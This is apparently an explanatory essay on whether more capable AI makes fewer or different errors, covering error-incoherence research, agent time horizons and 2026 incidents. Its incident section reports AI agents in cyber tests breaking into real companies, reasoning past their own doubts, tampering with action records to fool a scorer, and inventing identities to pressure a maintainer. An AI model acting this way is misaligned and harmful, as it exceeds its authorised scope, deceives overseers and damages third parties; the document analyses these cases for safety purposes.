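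RobertM's reply seems stronger for the tasks in this study. A model with a harmful goal would have little reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so we can't learn much about that goal from the pattern of its mistakes in chemistry. The questions about the model's own attitudes are more relevant, but they only measure how a model describes itself.

The study also includes a theoretical argument that coherent AI is hard to build. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule, and systems that optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible dynamical systems. RobertM answers with an argument written by the model Claude Opus 4.5: systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too, but developers have built them because training doesn't pick systems at random. Companies are also working hard to make AI that can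 pursue a goal over long tasks, because many customers want it.

Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which systematic error would come to dominate. They divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Greater capability can shrink the first gap, and random error as well, but it can't shrink the second, because the model is already doing what it learned to do. For example, if training rewarded guessing, a model would get better at earning that reward as it became more capable, and a growing share of its remaining error would come from the reward itself. The team did not measure the second gap because they believe it was not a serious problem in their tasks.

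### Different failures in one number

Another critic argues that the random share combines three failures that need different remedies:

- **The model loses track of something it knew.** A programmer describes a feature at the start of a long session, and many steps later the model builds something that doesn't fit the description.
- **The model never looks for the information.** It could have discovered a danger with one search or one question, but it goes ahead without checking.
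- **The model knows the facts and still makes a harmful choice.** Its training may have covered such situations badly, or two of its principles may conflict.

The critic predicts that the first kind is the most common on long tasks, and proposes a way to test this. Researchers could rerun the failed attempts and repeat the forgotten information just before the decision. If the model then chose correctly, it had originally failed because it lost track of that information. Researchers could also give the model an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted despite both changes would belong to the third kind. The prediction is plausible, but the critic has not run the experiment.

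Losing track of a fact and failing to look for one are both errors by the agent's own standards, and a more intelligent agent would presumably make both less often. A harmful choice made with full knowledge may be misalignment rather than an accident. The same model might do any of the three in some attempts and not in others, so we can't tell them apart from the variance alone.

### How the team changed its claims

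One of the researchers replied to RobertM on the forum, agreed with some of the criticism and promised revisions. The researcher accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and suggested a more precise name for what they had measured, "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same error when it attempts a task again. The researcher said they had not studied two other kinds of coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

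The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the original had "incoherence". The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, keeps the original term and reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract applies the word to the models' failures. This is an improvement, because a model can fail unpredictably on the few questions it gets wrong and still reason well on the rest.

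The summary for general readers changed more. RobertM quotes the original, which claimed that larger models don't reliably become less incoherent on hard problems and that the results shift the priorities of alignment research. The revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and the result for length as the most robust finding. It adds that the method works only where there is a well-defined right answer. It also changes "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents to "a piece of evidence".

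The revised abstract keeps some of the disputed claims. It still predicts industrial accidents and describes consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal as less likely. It also still emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, which is true, but that sentence omits the many other comparisons in which larger models were not more incoherent.

### The kind of error and the amount

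Other research suggests that systematic errors may make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow. A 2025 study looked for cases in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time. In larger models, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but these repeated errors stayed about as common or became more common. This may not conflict with the results of Hägele and colleagues, who also found that errors on easy questions became less random as models grew. But it would be rash to assume that the mistakes of very capable models will be mostly random.

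Repeated errors are also harder to detect. Many methods for spotting false answers compare several answers from the same model and treat disagreement as a warning, so they miss a mistake that the model makes every time. The 2025 study found that such mistakes often differ between models, and that checking with a second model could help catch them. This check may become less effective, because research that Hägele and colleagues cite finds that larger models make increasingly similar errors, even when different companies built them.

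Bostrom and Torres disagree first of all about how many mistakes an agent makes. Hägele and colleagues deliberately studied the kinds of errors models make, not how often they make them. They also report accuracy figures, which favour Bostrom because larger models generally made fewer errors on the same questions. However, longer tasks produced more errors, and people tend to give longer tasks to more capable models.

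If the finding about length also holds for much more capable systems, the accidents that remain on long tasks will be hard to reproduce. An engineer who reruns the task after a failure may see it succeed and conclude that the fault is gone. A successful test would also be weak evidence of safety. If an agent fails unpredictably in 1 run out of 100, ten test runs will all succeed about 90% of the time.

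## AI agents' failure rates on long tasks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by itself. It takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and one bad action may spoil the whole task, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long tasks.

### How small errors add up

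Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time, even though their success rates on single steps differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

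*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can make AI progress appear to slow down when it hasn't. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points to the score on single steps, but it makes the task the agent can complete ten times as long, as does improving from 99% to 99.9%.

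The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong. The table shows the chance of success for an agent that gets 99% of steps right at the first attempt:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
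| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of mistakes therefore reduces failures as much as making 90% fewer mistakes. But an agent can only repair a mistake if it notices it and the mistake is reversible.

Agents seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares about 30 failed attempts by a GPT-4 agent with about as many by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating an action that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information, situations where mistakes are hardest to notice.

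Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan for a long task and the knowledge it required, so the models only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to err when the text they were given included their own earlier errors, and the length of the text did not fully explain this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models could complete longer tasks, but making a model larger did not reduce the effect. It was weaker in models that reason before they answer.

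This is mixed evidence for Bostrom. More capable models can complete longer tasks, but making a model larger does not by itself reduce one cause of failure on long tasks. Developers reduced it only by changing how the models work.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit of task length, because one agent may do in a single action what another does in ten. METR, the non-profit where Kwa and colleagues worked, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent about six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%, which it calls the agent's time horizons. These measure how difficult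 the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The table compares the two horizons for four models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), and those for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed by the forum user tdo in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

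| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 25% |

The first three rows use METR's original task set and the last uses a larger one, so the growth between them is approximate. The 4 hours for Mythos comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), in which the commentator Ramez Naam read it from METR's chart.

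Kwa and colleagues found that the AI models they tested could reach even 80% reliability only on tasks four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. The task length they could handle was growing at almost the same speed at both success rates, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

Mythos was the newest model on METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in August 2026. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January that even its larger task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. If an agent passes nearly every test, its time horizon is beyond the hardest tasks, but the tests can't show how far.

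The human times add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on a forum, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from each other, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

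Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Task failure rates also don't measure how often agents cause accidents. An agent can fail harmlessly by running out of its computing budget, or it can pass the automatic test despite having done damage that the test doesn't check for.

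### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, during each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the work takes a person. Each agent therefore has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

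In this model, the horizon for a success rate *q* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *q* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

METR's figures only roughly fit a constant hazard, which predicts a ratio of 32%. The ratios in the table are 18–25%, so the agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than predicted. Ord thought that the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error, but most later figures are also below 32%.

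He took the good fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes. Alternatively, the group may have included both strong and weak workers, since most of the successes on the longest tasks would come from the strong ones.

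In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of still being on track after time *t* is:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing, and *k* describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but *k* changed little as models improved.

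The choice of curve hardly matters near 50% but matters enormously at the success rates that safety requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two versions predict:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

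The bottom rows are too uncertain to take literally. Ord points out that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher, and the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Whether the risk really falls during a task

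A falling hazard would be good news, since it would mean that an agent which has worked well for several hours is safer than one that has just started. But the same curve can appear when the hazard never changes, if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are of an easy kind, where the agent gets through each hour 90% of the time, and half are of a hard kind, where it does so 30% of the time:

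| Task length | Easy kind | Hard kind | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% |

The agent's hazard is constant on each kind of task, but combining the two makes it appear to fall as the agent works. If the hazard were constant overall, a 60% success rate at one hour would drop to 13% at four hours, but the last column shows 33%. This is because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

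Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no horizon curve of the usual types, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help detect one. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example above, the chance that both one-hour attempts succeed is 45% (the average of 0.9² and 0.3²), the same as for one two-hour attempt. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so succeeding once at the two-hour task would be more likely than succeeding twice at the one-hour task, and if the hazard rose, it would be less likely.

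Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, results for the five most capable models pointed to a rising hazard. Zhao compared attempts launched at different times to reduce the chance that a shared fault, such as a server problem, had made them look alike. In the newer data, results for three of the five models that allowed this comparison also pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao used all pairs of attempts on only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, this result disappeared for all ten of the leading models.

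The test also depends on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on longer. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an AI, the hazard will seem to rise even if it doesn't. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, which would distinguish a rising hazard from harder tasks.

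If the hazard rate rises during a task, that would fit self-conditioning, in which an agent that sees its earlier errors makes more of them. A falling rate would suggest that the agent learns about its task as it works. For now, working well for the first few hours is weak evidence that an agent will finish safely.

### Success on every attempt

An agent with a 50% success rate might always succeed at half its tasks and always fail at the other half, or it might have an even chance at each task. METR says agents fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. According to Zhao, that figure would have been only about 60%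 if the attempts had been independent.

An operator can avoid tasks that an agent is known to fail every time. Tasks it fails only sometimes are more dangerous, because a trial run may not reveal the problem.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures agents' consistency, robustness and predictability separately from their average success. Consistency is roughly whether an agent gets the same result each time, robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change, and predictability is whether people can tell when it will fail. An agent could improve its average a great deal without improving on any of these, for example by learning new tasks while remaining erratic on old ones.

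METR's data allow a rough check of how consistently agents succeed. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Ord's original model, which assumes a constant hazard, implies it would be four times shorter, so agents are more consistent than the model predicts. But a user who needs the agent to work every time still has to give it much shorter tasks.

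In Kwa and colleagues' data on models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) grew at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. By this measure, reliability has kept pace with capability but has not caught up, since the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same. The comparison does not cover success rates of 99% or more, where a small number of failures could matter most.

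### Fixed tasks and the tasks people assign

More capable agents fail less often at fixed tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, while Mythos completes 80% of those that take about four hours. So if an agent's model improves and its workload stays the same, it should fail less often, as Bostrom would expect.

The evidence from real work is less flattering, though it shows improvement too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

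| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This comparison is inexact, because the mix of work may have changed between March and October, and OpenAI estimated both the task times and the successes. Still, agents improved enough that researchers who moved from the shorter tasks in March to the longer ones in October would have seen the success rate rise from 23% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

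Agents also succeed much less often on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates from the companies' figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Mythos on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, and a specialist who knows it may finish much sooner. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. A low success rate at OpenAI is therefore consistent with a high one at METR, but it is a better guide to how often an agent fails at work.

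Other tests of practical work have had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its general index of AI capabilities.

METR expanded its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

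OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are failing less often at tasks of a given length. They don't show that agents are more likely to succeed at the average task, because people may be moving to longer tasks faster than the agents improve. If an agent's horizon doubles and its users assign tasks twice as long, its success rate may not change at all, and each failure could affect twice as much work.

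The total number of failures has probably risen anyway, because people use agents so much more. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. This is an imperfect measure of the number of tasks, since agents may have used more computing power on each one. But the failure rate on tasks of 2–4 hours fell only from 77% to 54% in the seven months from March, so a rise of about 43% in the number of tasks over that period would have been enough to cancel the improvement.

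## AI agents that broke into real organisations during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people while taking tests of their hacking ability, and some of the attacks succeeded. Whether these were accidents of the kind that Bostrom and Torres disagree about depends on what went wrong in each case. The people running the test may have set it up badly, the agent may have been mistaken about where it was, or it may have knowingly gone beyond its instructions. Only a mistaken belief is an error by the agent, while knowingly exceeding instructions is closer to misalignment.

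### Three Claude models on the open internet

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

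Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, did the most harm. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

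Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry where programmers download code. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. The true date probably looked invented because a model's training text ends some time before anyone uses the model. When real security scanners began installing the software, Mythos took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

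The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar attack prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The first two victims Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the break-ins. Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate at which Claude mistakes real systems for simulated ones could be higher, because in most runs it may never have come across a real system.

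### What each model did when it learned the truth

People made the first mistake by leaving the internet connection open and telling the models it was closed. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the runs as they happened, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

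The models' belief that they were in a simulation was also partly reasonable, because the people who should have known had told them so, and such tests often contain realistic details. But that belief makes an attack a mistake only if the agent would have stopped on learning the truth. Opus 4.7 and the research model learned the truth partway through, so we can see what difference knowing it made.

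| Model | Did it realise the target was real? | What it did next | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Yes, late in the run | Stopped | Configuration, then the agent's error |
| Mythos 5 | It suspected so, then dismissed the idea | Carried on | Configuration, then probably the agent's error |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, in all four runs | Carried on | Configuration, then unclear |

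The research model is the clearest case of error, because it stopped once it had identified its target as real. Anthropic would still have preferred it to stop sooner.

Opus 4.7 is the hardest to classify. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This was also a mistaken belief, but about what its instructions allowed. Anthropic's account of the other two runs is inconsistent. When describing the incident, Anthropic attributes this reasoning to only two runs, but in its analysis it writes that whenever a model recognised a real system and kept going, the model assumed this was part of the challenge. If the analysis is right, all four runs involved errors. If not, Opus may have knowingly attacked an outside company in two of them, although nobody had explicitly told it not to.

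Mythos probably did mistake the real internet for a simulation, since it had written that the attack would be wrong on the real internet. But its reasons for thinking the internet was simulated were poor, and they happened to let it finish its task. If it had learned in training to find such reasons whenever the truth would stop it from succeeding, the false belief would itself be a product of misalignment. One transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

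Mythos also had reason to stop even if it wasn't certain that the internet was real. The rule for when to guess applies here too. If attacking a real company is 999 times as bad as finding the flag is good, the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the company is simulated. An unfamiliar security certificate and a surprising date can't justify that much confidence. Anthropic also thinks Mythos went too far, whatever it believed about its environment. Mythos recognised the danger, as Bostrom would expect of a capable agent, but then argued itself out of taking the precaution.

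All of this depends on Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in describing the incident as an operational failure. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts for an independent review, which could show Opus's reasoning in the two unclear runs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger attack prompted Anthropic's review. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code in 41 worker processes on its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

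The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

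METR's investigators read these agents' reasoning and found that many knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely stopped them. Earlier accounts had suggested that the agents might have been as confused as Claude. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they may not have considered their work cheating, and a Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

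METR based this finding on automated scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the share of agents that knew is uncertain. It also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and warned that Sol might have described the agents too charitably. However, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought those actions were allowed. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. They didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it, so that reasoning is probably better evidence of what they believed than the records of their actions.

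OpenAI classifies the behaviour as misaligned in both its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and traces part of the cause to training. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely, just as a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing.

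But the attack also depended on a factual error. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using the specified weakness. A calculated flag would have passed, but many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. Some also hoped to find their target software there, although METR couldn't establish that they had any good reason to expect it.

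So the attack was misaligned, and it was also a mistake by the agents' own standards. Better-informed agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated. A more intelligent agent might make fewer such mistakes without becoming more willing to follow its instructions.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and to an earlier message board, but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained control of a shared software service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face over the following week. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with them until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Axios' *OpenAI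 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better supervision could have stopped the agents, but the lack of it doesn't explain why they attacked Hugging Face.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

A similar incident happened a few days later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose job is to find such dangers. AISI was testing agents on hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world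 harm, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. The human error was therefore to misjudge the risk.

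It is less clear whether the agents made a mistake or knowingly did wrong. Inventing people to put pressure on the maintainer looks like deliberate deception, but an agent might do the same if it thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. AISI calls the behaviour "potentially deceptive" and the targets "in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents believed the targets were real. It is less plausible that the agents didn't know such conduct was unwelcome. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and in Anthropic's test it had recognised without being told that an attack on real systems would be wrong.

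### Whether more capable models did worse

Anthropic's newest model behaved best, which the company says is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. That would support Bostrom, but the three models faced different scenarios and clues, and two of them appear in only one run each. The research model found a cloud account that clearly didn't belong to the exercise. Opus might have stopped if it had found the same clue, and the research model might have carried on if it had been in Opus's scenario. Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident.

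AISI's figures look more like a fair comparison, since several models took its tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. To turn these counts into error rates, we would need to know how many runs each model had on each of AISI's two challenges. The 19 actions also aren't independent, because they came from only 10 runs, and an agent that has started to deceive someone may well take several more unauthorised actions.

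In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two are comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. This training probably mattered more than size if OpenAI launched similar numbers of agents on each model, but if it launched far more on the research model, that alone may explain most of the gap.

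OpenAI's comparisons within a single model are more useful. During one of its training runs, the research model increasingly probed parts of its computing environment that it wasn't supposed to touch. Training is meant to make a model more capable, and here it also seems to have made the model less obedient. Because the model had earned rewards for such probing, this is evidence about misalignment and doesn't show that the model made more mistakes.

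Agents that had more time to work were also more likely to join the message board. This could happen even if their risk of breaking the rules didn't rise from one hour to the next, because small risks add up over a long run, as they do with failures. People value persistence because it lets agents finish long tasks, but it also gives agents more chances to break the rules.

A model's instructions and surrounding software can matter more than any of these factors. In a test OpenAI devised after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100. A comparison between two models would have to use the same instructions and software for both.

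The evidence that recent models can do more damage is stronger than the evidence that their error rate has changed. Claude needed only basic techniques to get into its three victims' systems, but OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses. METR believes OpenAI's agents reached some milestones by sharing what they learned, and that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached these even if it had run for a very long time.

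A more capable model can cause more harm even if it makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak model mistakes a real company for a simulated one in 1 run out of 1,000, and 5% of its attacks succeed. It will break into a real company once in 20,000 runs on average. If a stronger model makes the mistake half as often but 50% of its attacks succeed, it will break into a real company five times in 20,000 runs.

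A list of incidents can make capable models look more error-prone than they are, because a weak agent may hold the same false belief, attack the same company and fail without anyone noticing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, or tell whether it is rising, without knowing how many runs they came from and how many failed attempts went unrecorded.

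## Would a superintelligence cause more accidents than humans?

A superintelligence could make mistakes far less often than people and still cause more accidents, if it made many more decisions or if each mistake did more harm. Nobody can measure these quantities because no superintelligence exists, but a simple model shows how much lower than people's its error rate would have to be to avoid causing more accidents.

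### Multiplying errors by exposure

Suppose that an agent takes *n* consequential decisions in a year. Each has a probability *p* of being an error, and each error has a probability *c* of becoming a catastrophe, so any one decision causes a catastrophe with probability *pc*. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is:

1 − (1 − *pc*)^*n*

When this is small, it is almost exactly *npc*. Here is an invented example:

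| | People | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a year (*n*) | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Error rate (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Errors in a year (*np*) | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that an error becomes a catastrophe (*c*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk of catastrophe in a year (*npc*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a superintelligence errs 100 times less often than people, but makes 1,000 times as many decisions, and each of its errors is ten times as likely to become a catastrophe. The additional decisions and more dangerous errors raise the risk of catastrophe by a factor of 10,000, while the lower error rate reduces it by a factor of 100, so the overall risk is 100 times higher than with people.

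If H stands for humans and S for the superintelligence, S is safer when *n*ₛ*p*ₛ*c*ₛ is less than *n*ₕ*p*ₕ*c*ₕ. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*p*ₕ / *p*ₛ > (*n*ₛ / *n*ₕ) × (*c*ₛ / *c*ₕ)

The right-hand side is 10,000 here, so the superintelligence would have to err on fewer than 1 in 10 million decisions to be safer than people. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the result can reverse:

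| Change to the superintelligence | Risk in a year | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 100 times higher |
| Its errors become catastrophes no more often than people's | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| It takes only 10,000 decisions | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower |
| It errs on 1 decision in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower |
| Only 1 of its errors in 10 million becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower |

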